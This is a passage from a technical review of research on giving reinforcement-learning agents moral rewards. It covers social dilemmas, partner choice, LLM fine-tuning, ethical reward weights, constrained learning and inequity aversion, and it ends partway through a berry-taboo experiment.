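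A selfish agent learns from its own payoff. With r as the agent's payoff and r_o as its opponent's, the main moral rewards are:

$$R_{\text{utilitarian}}=r+r_o \qquad R_{\text{equality}}=1-\frac{|r-r_o|}{r+r_o}$$

$$R_{\text{deontological}}=\begin{cases}-5 & \text{if it defects after the opponent cooperated}\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{kindness}}=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if it cooperates}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

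Deontological ethics judges acts by whether they conform to a norm, here "do not defect against a cooperator". The equality and kindness agents represent virtue ethics, which judges conduct by traits of character. A sixth type, the mixed-virtue agent, learns from an equal blend of the equality and kindness rewards, with the kindness reward scaled down to 1.

These rewards replace the game payoff, whereas RAWL·E and PriENE add a sanction to it. A deontological or kindness agent therefore learns nothing from losing points, and a utilitarian agent gives its own loss the same weight as its opponent's gain.

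Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing 100 times, with 10,000 rounds per run. The agents kept a table of Q-values for each combination of both players' last moves, and their share of random moves fell from 100% at the start to zero at the end. In the next table, "cooperative types" means the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed-virtue agents, which behaved almost identically. Percentages are shares of runs at the end of training.

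| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative types | 100% both cooperate | 100% both cooperate | 100% both cooperate |
| Selfish with a cooperative type | 100% selfish agent exploits | 56–57% selfish agent exploits | Up to 43% selfish agent exploits |
| Two selfish agents | 100% both defect | 21% both cooperate | 36% both defect |
| Two equality agents | 50% both defect | 40% both defect | 48% both defect |

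In the prisoner's dilemma, replacing one of two selfish agents with a cooperative one raises the total payoff but lowers the worst-off player's payoff. Two selfish agents get 2 points each per round. When a utilitarian replaces one of them, the pair gets 5 points instead of 4, but the utilitarian gets only 1. An experimenter who measured only social welfare would count this as a success for the ethical agent.

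The volunteer's dilemma and stag hunt figures don't show how a well-trained selfish agent would play. Against a partner that always cooperates, such an agent would always defect in the volunteer's dilemma (earning 5 points rather than 4) and always cooperate in the stag hunt (also 5 rather than 4). The learners split fairly evenly between cooperating and defecting in both games, probably because early partners move at random, and against a random partner both moves earn an average of 3 points in either game. The move a learner comes to favor then depends on chance, and some learners never correct it. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a random partner earns an average of 3 points and cooperating earns 2, so every selfish learner comes to favor defecting.

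Equality agents did worse on equality than agents that weren't trying to achieve it. Mutual defection is exactly as equal as mutual cooperation, so their reward doesn't favor the better outcome. They also exploited cooperative types in 15–20% of prisoner's dilemma runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to unfinished learning, since these agents slowly became cooperative in longer experiments. The measured difference between the principles therefore partly reflects how fast agents learn them.

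Blending equality with kindness removed both the slow learning and the self-protection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-virtue agent facing a defector receives 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting. The kindness reward therefore outweighs the equality reward, and the agent cooperates even though it is exploited. It became more defensive only when equality was weighted very heavily.

The deontological agent's unfailing cooperation with selfish partners is harder to explain by its principle. Its norm forbids defecting against cooperators but permits either move against defectors. Once the opponent has defected, both moves are worth 0 to the agent, and since all its Q-values start at 0, the values of the two moves stay tied. Its cooperation must then come from how the program breaks ties. If the program broke them at random, the agent would defect against defectors about half the time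 and still obey the norm.

### When agents choose their partners

In fixed pairs, an exploited agent cannot switch partners. In a second study, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let agents choose whom to play. Earlier work had found that partner choice could produce cooperation even among purely selfish learners, since agents that benefit from being chosen have an incentive to behave well.

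Each population had 16 agents of nine types. The types were a selfish agent, four pro-social agents (utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness) and their four antisocial opposites, such as an anti-utilitarian that tries to minimize the total payoff and an aggressive agent that gets a reward for defecting. One type made up half of each population, with a single agent of every other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one prisoner's dilemma. A lone cooperator now received 0, and two defectors received 1 each. The researchers ran each of the nine populations 20 times.

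Cooperation was highest in populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, at about 70% by the end. The kindness majority reached that level early, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000 and then recovered, while the utilitarian majority stayed near 60% for the first 10,000 episodes. Total reward followed much the same pattern as cooperation. The utilitarian, kindness and equality majorities had the highest minimum reward, about 1.5. This minimum is the lower payoff in each game, averaged over games, so it does not measure how the poorest agent fared over time.

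Part of this difference comes from the number of pro-social agents in each population. With a utilitarian majority, 11 of the 16 agents are pro-social, so cooperation would reach about 69% if they always cooperated and the others never did. The overall rate is therefore weak evidence of whether ethical agents improve the conduct of others.

The selfish agent's behaviour is better evidence of that. It mostly defected in nearly every population, and with a utilitarian majority its cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training. With an equality majority, it cooperated nearly 40% of the time. Tennant and colleagues link this to the equality agents' own cooperation rate of about 40%. Another reason may be that an equality agent does best by matching its partner's move, so a selfish agent gains less by defecting against it than against an agent that always cooperates. The trait that made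 equality agents poor partners in the first study seems to have helped them restrain a selfish one.

### A norm that leads agents to seek out defectors

Surprisingly, cooperation in the population with a deontological majority dropped to 60% within 1,000 episodes and stayed there, even though the deontological agents learned to cooperate almost always. They mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which then exploited them.

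Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the norm. An agent that may not defect against a cooperator is safest with a partner that has just defected, because then it cannot break the rule. Agents move at random 5% of the time, and half of those moves are defections, so a fully trained deontological agent expects a penalty of 0.125 per game (2.5% of 5) with a cooperator and none with a defector. Losing the game doesn't affect its reward, so even this seemingly small advantage makes defectors the better partners.

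Deontological agents earned the lowest game reward of any agent type, though their moral reward was often high. The minimum reward in their population was between 0.5 and 1.0, no higher than the payoff for mutual defection. An experimenter who measured only compliance with the norm would have judged this population a success.

More generally, pro-social agents earned less than selfish and antisocial ones, much like the norm-followers among cheaters in the 1998 version of the finder-keeper model. Partner choice did not protect them, since agents often chose selfish players about as readily as anyone else. Every population in the experiment, including the one with a selfish majority, mixed pro-social agents with others, so the results show the effect of changing the mix rather than the difference between an ethical society and a baseline.

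### The same rewards in language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, a small language model, with the deontological and utilitarian rewards. The model read a payoff table and the previous round's moves, then answered with one of two neutral labels. It played the prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 training episodes, either against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, or against another model in training. The researchers ran each condition with five random seeds.

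Against tit-for-tat, the model with the deontological reward soon stopped defecting against cooperators, and the model with the utilitarian reward learned mutual cooperation. The model trained on its own payoffs learned to defect. It is a weak baseline even by selfish standards, since steady defection earns 1 point per round against tit-for-tat and steady cooperation earns 3. It probably did badly because training rewarded each move separately, without counting its effect on the next move.

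Models that had first learned the selfish strategy partly unlearned it when the researchers switched to a moral reward halfway through training. In later tests, these models played much like those that had received only moral rewards.

The researchers then tested the models on four other games, with new labels for the moves. In all four, the deontological model almost never defected against cooperators but mostly defected against defectors. Its predecessor in the 2023 study had let defectors exploit it every time. Both learned from a penalty for the same offence, which supports the view that the learner, rather than the norm, made the earlier agent exploitable.

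The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the game, even when the highest total payoff required defection. It had learned to cooperate because that served its principle in the training game, and it did not adjust when the payoffs changed. When the researchers reused the training labels with their meanings swapped, the models' behaviour changed, so the models had learned something about the labels as well as the payoffs.

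*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that a moral framework carries over. It also criticizes the method for training only the model's answers and not its reasoning. The utilitarian model's failure gives some support to that objection. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead calculates the best moves for a self-interested and a moral type of player and trains GPT-4o to copy them, but it still begins from a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

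*Pedagogical Games*, from 2026, reports much broader transfer. A model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, and not after pairwise games of reciprocity like those in the 2025 study. The complexity of the game also had to suit the model's ability. So the players an agent trains with may affect what it learns from a principle, as well as how well it does by following that principle afterwards.

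### Which moral type survives

*Why Are We Moral?* tests the effect of company by having language-model agents with assigned moral types live, hunt and reproduce together. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents care about those who share their concern for others, kin-focused agents care about their family, and selfish agents care about themselves. Each run starts with two agents of each type, and children inherit their parents' type. The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members at step 80.

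| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden from others | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The type of agent that survived most often depended on the setting. Kin-focused agents did best in the standard world, where universal agents helped them and they spent their surplus on their own children. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents did best by sharing among themselves and excluding free-riders. When agents could not see each other's types, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook allies for selfish agents, while universal agents avoided this mistake because they helped everyone.

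Most settings had only four runs, so these results are worth following up but don't support firm rankings. The clearest contrast is for kin-focused agents, which survived in six of eight standard runs and in none of the four with scarce food. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. The paper's general claims also go somewhat beyond its counts. It says universal agents lead when others are hard to judge, citing the setting with less communication, but reciprocal agents survived more often in that setting. It also calls selfishness strongly disfavoured in every setting, but selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones in the standard world.

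### Why "ethical agents" are not one condition

Averaging the results of the four ethical societies in the PriENE experiment would hide differences between them. As a group, they would do better than the egoists on all three measures, with total welfare of 75.3 berries against 69.1, a minimum of 2.5 against 2.1 and a Gini index of 0.41 against 0.43. But utilitarian agents increased inequality, egalitarian agents reduced the total, and nearly all the improvement in the minimum came from the egalitarian and PriENE societies.

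Researchers turn the same principle into different rewards, so naming the principle is not enough either. A utilitarian PriENE agent gets a fixed bonus when the total rises and keeps its ordinary reward for eating. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian is rewarded with the total itself and gets no separate reward for its own payoff. The PriENE utilitarians formed the most unequal of the five berry societies, while selfish partners exploited Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other.

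A good result in a uniform society also does not carry over to a mixed one. Two deontological agents cooperated in every run of the prisoner's dilemma, the best possible outcome for the pair. But when 16 agents could choose their partners, the deontological agents sought out the players most likely to exploit them. Conversely, equality agents often failed to cooperate with each other, but when they were the majority, they drew more cooperation from a selfish agent than any other majority did.

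## The ethical gathering game: setting rewards so that ethical behaviour is optimal

Woodgate, Tennant and their colleagues chose the size of their ethical rewards by hand, such as 0.4 for raising the minimum or −5 for defecting against a cooperator. If the reward is too small, selfish behaviour remains the best choice, and if it is too large, agents may neglect their task. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) calculate how large the reward has to be, a procedure they call ethical embedding. In their test, two agents of unequal ability both survived every game. The more capable agent ended with 20% to 58% fewer apples than without the ethical reward, and in the version where it lost the most, most of the lost apples benefited neither agent.

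### The smallest sufficient weight

Each agent has an individual reward R₀ for its own task and an ethical reward with two parts. The normative part, R_N, is a penalty for breaking a moral requirement, and the evaluative part, R_E, is a bonus for praiseworthy acts. The agent learns from the weighted sum

$$r'=R_0+w\,(R_N+R_E)$$

A policy counts as ethical if no other policy does better on either ethical part. The designer targets the ethical policy with the highest individual reward and looks for the smallest weight w that makes that policy the agent's best choice.

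Suppose policy A yields 10 units of individual value and 0 of ethical value, while policy B yields 7 and 2. A is worth 10 to the agent and B is worth 7 + 2w, so B wins once w exceeds 1.5. More generally, let V₀ be a policy's individual value and Vₑ its ethical value. The target p beats a less ethical rival q when

$$w>\frac{V_0(q)-V_0(p)}{V_e(p)-V_e(q)}$$

The weight has to exceed the largest of these ratios. In a finite world, only finitely many policies pick one definite action in each state, so a large enough weight always exists. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* points out that the single-agent version has the practical advantage that any standard learning algorithm can then train the agent.

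This method puts ethics strictly first. If a policy C yields 1 unit of individual value and 2.5 of ethical value, C replaces B as the target and the weight must exceed 12. The agent then gives up 6 units of individual value to gain 0.5 of ethical value. That may be right for saving a life but seems excessive for a small courtesy, so whether the trade is reasonable depends heavily on the ethical rewards the designer starts with. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take those rewards as given and recommend that an ethics expert oversee the design.

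### The theorem for several agents

With several agents, the best policy for one may depend on what the others do. The theorem therefore assumes a finite game in which every agent has a policy with two properties, whatever the others do:

- No other policy gives the agent a better normative or evaluative result.
- No other ethical policy gives it more individual reward.

If such policies exist, they form a dominant equilibrium at some positive weight and at any larger one, meaning that each agent does best by following its own ethical policy regardless of how the others behave. This is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is only the best reply to the policies the others are following.

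These assumptions exclude many hard moral cases. If an agent can perform a praiseworthy act only by breaking a requirement, no policy is best on both ethical parts. The theorem also doesn't apply if the right act depends on what others do. According to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, checking whether a game meets the assumptions is an open problem.

To find the weight, they first compute the target policies with a method that ranks ethical reward above individual reward. They then take one agent at a time, hold the others to their ethical policies, and calculate the weight needed to make ethical conduct that agent's best reply. They apply the largest of these weights to every agent. The search also requires that a weight large enough against ethical partners be large enough against any other partners.

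The stag hunt from Tennant and colleagues' first study shows how this can fail. Suppose cooperating earns an ethical reward of 1, multiplied by a weight w. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 5 + w for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so any positive weight is enough. Against a defector, it gets 1 + w for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so the weight must exceed 1. A search that assumes ethical partners could return a weight of 0.1, which would give two defectors no reason to change. A weight above 1 would solve the problem, as the theorem guarantees, but this search would not find it.

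### Two agents and a donation box

The gathering game has two agents on a 4 by 3 grid with three cells where apples grow. An empty cell has a 5% chance of growing a new apple on each step if no agent is standing on it. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive. When both reach the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. Agents can also put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

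| Event | Individual reward | Ethical reward before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Each step with fewer than 10 apples | −1 | 0 |
| Gathering an apple | +1 | 0 |
| Donating with more than 10 apples, if the box has room | −1 | +0.7 |
| Trying to take from the box with 10 or more apples | 0 | −1 |

When both agents have a surplus and no apples are nearby, donating earns an immediate reward of 0.7w − 1, which is positive only if the weight w is above 1.43. The calculated weights are higher, at 2.2, 2.6 and 1.9 for boxes that hold 1, 5 and 15 apples, probably because a step spent donating delays the next harvest. For the 5-apple box, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the other only 1.6, so both received 2.6.

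The ethical reward can change which policy is best, as the designers intend, because it is not potential-based. It also avoids the drop-and-recovery loophole in RAWL·E's sanction, because a well-off agent that donates an apple and takes it back gets 0.7w − 1 − w, which is negative for every positive weight w.

### Survival, and what it took from the abler agent

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained the agents for 60,000 episodes in each version of the game, then tested them in 50 games of 400 steps. Baseline agents learned from the individual reward alone. This comparison is cleaner than RAWL·E's because the individual rewards are the same in both societies. The table shows the average number of apples at the end of a game, and the "held by both" column is the sum of the two agents' averages.

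| Version | Less efficient agent | More efficient agent | Held by both | Left in box | Both survived | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.5 | 34.5 | 43.0 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 43.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 36.5 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 27.0 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The Gini index here includes a correction for small groups, so it reaches 1 when one of the two agents has everything. Without the correction, all four values would be half as large.

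With the smallest box, the more efficient agent ended with 7 fewer apples than in the baseline and the less efficient one with 7 more. With the largest box, the efficient agent ended with 19.9 fewer, but its partner gained only 3.9. Most of the difference stayed in the box, because agents are rewarded for donating as long as there is room, even when nobody needs the apples, and those with enough apples are penalised for taking any out.

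Inequality falls as the box grows, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues emphasize, but the less efficient agent also does worse, and the two agents together hold 37% fewer apples with the largest box than with the smallest. The smallest box is the best of the three ethical versions by maximin and social welfare, and the largest is best only by the Gini index. A reserve might be useful in a longer game where agents eat their apples, but here they only accumulate them. Rewarding donations only while some agent is below the threshold would probably avoid most of the waste.

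The paper doesn't report individual returns, so these apple counts are the best available measure of how the ethical reward affected each agent's return. They are a reasonable guide for the efficient agent, which gains 1 for each apple it gathers and loses 1 for each it donates. They probably understate the less efficient agent's gain, because reaching 10 apples also ends its penalty of 1 per step.

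Survival in all 50 games is strong evidence that these trained agents cooperate reliably, although a failure rate of up to about 6% could still produce that result by chance. It is weaker evidence that new training runs would turn out the same way, and the paper mentions no repeat runs. The agents also discount rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, so a reward 20 steps away counts for about 1% of its value. Agents that discount less might need different weights.

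### Why not build the priority into the agent?

An alternative is to give agents the two rewards separately and have them rank the ethical one first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this with the middle box. Both agents always survived, but the efficient one ended with about 5 fewer apples than under the embedding. When the agents instead ranked their individual rewards first, only the efficient one survived.

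They prefer the embedding because a designer may not control how other people's agents learn or what those agents prioritise. But the designer must be able to add to the rewards the agents learn from, as a regulator can with a fine or a subsidy. A company that won't let outsiders choose its agent's learning algorithm may not let them set the agent's reward either.

### Five agents and an approximate weight

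The exact method becomes impractical in large worlds because it has to compute optimal policies. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with trial and error. The agents observe only part of the world and learn with neural networks, which may not converge to the best policy, so the formal guarantee no longer holds.

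The method starts by training a reference group that puts ethical reward first. It then searches for a weight between 0 and 10 by repeatedly halving the interval. At each candidate weight, it trains a new group on the combined reward and checks whether the group's total ethical return is within 4 points of the reference group's. If so, the search moves to lower weights, and otherwise to higher ones. After six rounds, the remaining interval is less than 0.2 wide. Designing one environment therefore takes seven training runs, before any agents train in the finished version.

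The new gathering game has five agents, a box with room for 15 apples and more than 10⁶⁴ possible states. Each agent needs 40 apples within 500 steps. An efficient agent has an 85% chance of picking up an apple it reaches, and an inefficient one has a 15% chance. Two of the five agents are efficient in one world, and four are efficient in the other. The calculated weight was 2.5 for the first world and about 1.72 for the second.

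| Share of games in which all five survived | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (weight of 0) | 10% | 66% |
| Reference group | 100% | 99% |
| New agents trained with the calculated weight | 100% | 98% |

The new agents learned independently, using a different algorithm from the one used in the search, so the weight worked with more than one learning algorithm. Weights of 5 or more reduced individual return and barely improved ethical return, which supports looking for a small weight.

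Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say the new agents achieved better individual returns than the reference group. This holds for the efficient agents on average, but not for the inefficient ones. The published averages for all five agents sum to 24.0 for the new group and 29.1 for the reference group in the first world, and to 60.4 and 67.2 in the second. The only inefficient agent in the second world did much worse, with a return of −18.1 compared with −7.9. It nearly always survived, but it probably spent longer below the threshold, which the survival rate doesn't measure. The paper gives no individual returns for the baseline, so it is unclear whether the embedding raised or lowered these agents' individual rewards overall, or by how much.

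The search would not have detected that agent's losses, because it checks only total ethical return. In principle, extra donations by one agent could also make up for another's misconduct.

### Weights and hard constraints

A hard constraint rules out some policies, and the agent maximizes its individual reward among the rest. In the earlier example, if a designer required an ethical value of at least 2, the agent would choose B. If A's individual value rose from 10 to 100, the agent would still choose B under the constraint, but the weight needed to make B optimal would rise from just over 1.5 to just over 46.5.

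A constraint can also select compromises that no weight can. Suppose policy D yields 8 units of individual value and 1 of ethical value. With a weighted sum, D beats A only if w is above 2 and beats B only if w is below 1, so no weight makes D the best of the three. Requiring an ethical value of at least 1 selects D. This limitation of weighted sums doesn't affect the embedding, which is designed to reach the highest ethical value, but it matters to designers who would accept a lower one.

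Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express the norm as a logical formula, separate from the reward. A formula might require an agent to reach its goal and avoid a pit with a probability of at least 0.5. Their algorithm improves the agent's policy while ensuring that it satisfies the formula. They prove that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve but that may not be the best overall, and demonstrate it on small single-agent examples.

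The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) makes a similar distinction between approaches that reward ethical behaviour and those that only penalize or forbid unethical behaviour. The gathering game uses both a bonus and a penalty.

### When the average hides the bad episodes

Two recent studies compare weights and constraints experimentally. Both test single agents, so neither measures how a society fares or how agents respond to each other.

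Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and meets various creatures. In their main task, killing a harmless creature such as a cow counts as a violation, and the agent can grow plants for food instead. They compare four training methods:

- A fixed penalty for each violation, which in some versions also ends the game after one or several violations.
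- A weighted sum of the game reward and an ethical penalty.
- A Lagrangian constraint, which raises or lowers the penalty during training until the average number of violations per episode meets a limit.
- A per-episode budget, under which the game reward counts only while the episode stays within a set number of violations.

Without any ethical training, the agent scored 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. With violations reduced to almost none, every method scored about 16% lower. All four methods lay on the same curve of average score against average violations.

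An average can hide large differences, however. An agent with one violation in every second episode has the same average as one with five violations in every tenth. Singh and colleagues therefore compared how violations were spread across episodes for three agents with similar scores:

| Method | Mean score | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one violation | Mean violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
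|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that averages can mislead. The Lagrangian agent had a slightly lower average violation rate than the other agent but exceeded one violation three times as often. The difference is small in absolute terms, and the Lagrangian agent's training limited only its average. The weighted agent looks far worse, but its average violation rate is also nearly twice as high, so the problem is visible in its average.

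The difference was larger in a second task, where the agent could harvest only 8 units of wood per episode without penalty. The two agents had similar scores, but the budget agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. This result is less reliable because each method had only three training runs and one run on this task collapsed.

These findings matter most when a designer tolerates some violations. An exact ethical embedding is designed to achieve the highest possible ethical value, so an agent cannot make up for an avoidable lapse in one episode by behaving well in another. The strictest weights in Craftax also brought violations close to zero. The approximate embedding, however, allows a shortfall of up to 4 points in average ethical return, so its agents could in principle concentrate their lapses in a few games.

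### Constrained learners in moral dilemmas

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 98 grid-world versions of the trolley problem, where an agent may have to pull a lever or push someone to save others from a runaway trolley. Each task has a ranked list of norms, such as avoiding direct personal harm first and minimizing total harm second. An agent's moral score gives higher-ranked norms so much weight that any noticeable improvement on one outweighs any changes in the norms below it.

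The researchers compared an agent trained only on its task, one whose reward also included a weighted moral penalty, and two constrained learners that maximize task reward under a limit on expected moral cost. The constrained learners were PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty as in Craftax, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep each policy update within the limit. In the classic trolley problem, where a lever diverts the trolley from five people to one, the moral scores under a norm of minimizing harm were:

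| Agent | Moral score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Weighted moral penalty | 0.935 |
| CPO | 0.890 |
| Random moves | 0.297 |
| Task reward only | 0.037 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.024 |

The weighted penalty scored highest in all 14 combinations of scenario and norm ranking that Rosen and colleagues report. CPO did better than random moves in 12 of them, while PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random in 13. Both learners use the same kind of constraint, so PPO-Lagrangian's poor scores are not evidence against constraints in general.

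The weighted agent also had an advantage, since its penalty used the same ranking of norms as the moral score, and experts designed its reward. The constrained learners received the same cost signal, but only had to keep it under a limit. In a dilemma where every option harms someone, a limit set too low is impossible to meet, and one set too high may allow the worse option. This could explain some of the failures, though the experiment doesn't test it.

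The two-part ethical reward in the gathering game does not rank conflicting norms. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the embedding to several values in order of priority in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. They demonstrate it with an autonomous vehicle that must balance safety, comfort and its own progress, and that learns different behaviour depending on which value comes first.

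## Inequity aversion and arbitrary rules: when norms help or hinder learning

In the gathering game, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues made ethical behaviour each agent's best policy, but an agent still has to find that policy by trial and error. This is hard when an act causes harm only much later. A norm may help by penalising the act immediately. It may also hinder learning, because agents then have to learn the norm as well as the task. Experiments with envy, food taboos and unwritten rules have found both effects.

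### Envy and guilt as penalties

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learning agents a dislike of unequal rewards. They started from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 and that others have used to explain how people behave in laboratory games. In a group of N agents, where agent i receives the reward rᵢ, its utility is

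$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy. The β term penalizes it for having more, which they liken to guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, in a group of five, an agent with 6 points loses 20 points to envy if the other four have 10 each, while an agent with 10 points loses only 0.2 to guilt if the other four have 6 each.

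The formula needs a change before it can work in a game that unfolds over time. Two agents rarely eat an apple on the same step, so a step-by-step comparison would find inequality even between agents that eat equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore apply the penalties to a smoothed reward e, which each agent j builds up from its past rewards:

$$e_j^{t}=\gamma\lambda\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^{t}$$

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Every agent can observe everyone's smoothed reward.

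Smoothing also makes the guilt penalty larger than the value of β suggests. If one agent steadily earns δ more per step than each of the others, the gap in smoothed rewards grows toward δ/(1 − γλ). If γλ is 0.95, the gap approaches 20δ, and a β of 0.05 is enough to cancel the agent's advantage.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games where an apple is worth 1 point. Any agent can fine another with a beam that takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the user, so each fine lowers the group's total by the value of 51 apples. The baseline agents learn with the same algorithm but without the inequality penalties.

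In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while waste covers less than 40% of a separate river. Waste builds up in the river, and each episode starts with too much for apples to grow, so some agents must leave the field and clean before anyone can eat. The agents that stay in the field get most of the benefit.

Harvest closely resembles the commons game of Perolat and colleagues but uses fines instead of time-outs. The chance that an apple regrows on a given step is 5% if at least three apples remain nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. Agents cooperate in Harvest by leaving apples alone, whereas in Cleanup they cooperate by doing extra work.

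| Penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Group does poorly | Group does poorly |
| Guilt, all five agents | Large gain; two agents do much of the cleaning | Small gain |
| Envy | No gain | Much larger gain, even with one envious agent |

Hughes and colleagues present these results as learning curves. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports collective rewards of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for their inequity-averse agents. The learning curves for Harvest show collective return, apples eaten and sustainability, but not equality. So although the formula penalizes inequality directly, it is unclear whether envy made the harvest more equal.

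### Why each penalty suits a different game

A guilty agent in Cleanup can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for others. The agent learns this connection quickly by trial and error. In Harvest, an agent's lead over the others depends on exactly where the apples are, so guilt is a noisy signal of when to hold back.

Envious agents influence others by fining them. With α = 5 in a group of five, an envious agent loses 1.25 points per step for every point by which another agent's smoothed reward exceeds its own. It loses 1 point when it fines that agent, but the fine can remove the whole gap. In Harvest, the agents ahead are usually those that have just eaten too much, so they are fined soon after overeating and learn to hold back. In Cleanup, a fine may discourage an agent from staying in the apple field, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

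A short calculation from Hughes and colleagues' appendix shows why guilt needs company. Suppose that, in the short run, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d > c, and that x of N agents cooperate. A defector is then (d − c)x/N ahead of the group's average. If g is the weight of guilt after smoothing, cooperating pays better when

$$c>d-g\,(d-c)\frac{x}{N}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{x}{N}>\frac{1}{g}$$

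With g = 2, cooperation is worthwhile only once more than half the group cooperates, and with g = 1 or less it never is. Early in Cleanup, several agents clean by chance, which can put the group above the threshold. In Harvest, agents learn to over-harvest first, so the group starts below the threshold.

In both games, defecting brings an immediate reward but harms the group later, and a learner has trouble connecting the two. The penalty for inequality comes much sooner than the collective loss, so the learner can learn from it instead. To test this explanation, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer helped in Harvest. This is good evidence for their explanation, because only the timing of the penalty changed.

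### What the penalties cost

Fines used up much of what the envious groups gained in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient. Guilt avoids this waste, but guilty agents are easy to exploit, and guilt works only if they make up most of the group.

Envy can also destroy value without any benefit to cooperation. In a small test game, two players have apples in separate rooms, and the one with fewer can press a button that removes all the other's uncollected apples. Baseline agents had no reason to press it, but envious agents pressed it anyway. Doing so can make the players more equal, but it lowers the total and gives the worse-off player no more apples, so neither a utilitarian nor a follower of maximin would approve. In a companion game, guilty agents gave away apples they could have eaten.

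### Rewards with no moral content

An extra reward may also increase cooperation just by leading agents to explore more. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* gives agents a bonus when their actions or messages change what other agents do, whether or not the change is fair or helpful. These agents earned more in total than the inequity-averse ones in both games.

*From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023) compared several such rewards in Cleanup. All improved only marginally on the baseline, and a curiosity reward, which has no social element, did about as well as the influence reward. Groups whose members gave different weights to others' rewards did better than groups whose members were all alike. The study used a different baseline learner, so its results don't contradict the large gain from guilt. But they mean that a higher collective return is weak evidence that fairness in particular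 caused the gain, unless the experiment also tests a morally neutral reward. The delay test doesn't replace that comparison, because a curiosity reward would probably also stop helping if it came late.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

Hughes and colleagues built the penalties into the agents. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead let agents learn to punish each other, and asked whether a rule with no purpose could help them learn this.

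Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, gather berries of 24 colours for 1,000 steps. Berries are plentiful, so there is no commons to protect. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps after an agent eats it. From then on, every berry the agent eats is worth 1 point instead of 4.

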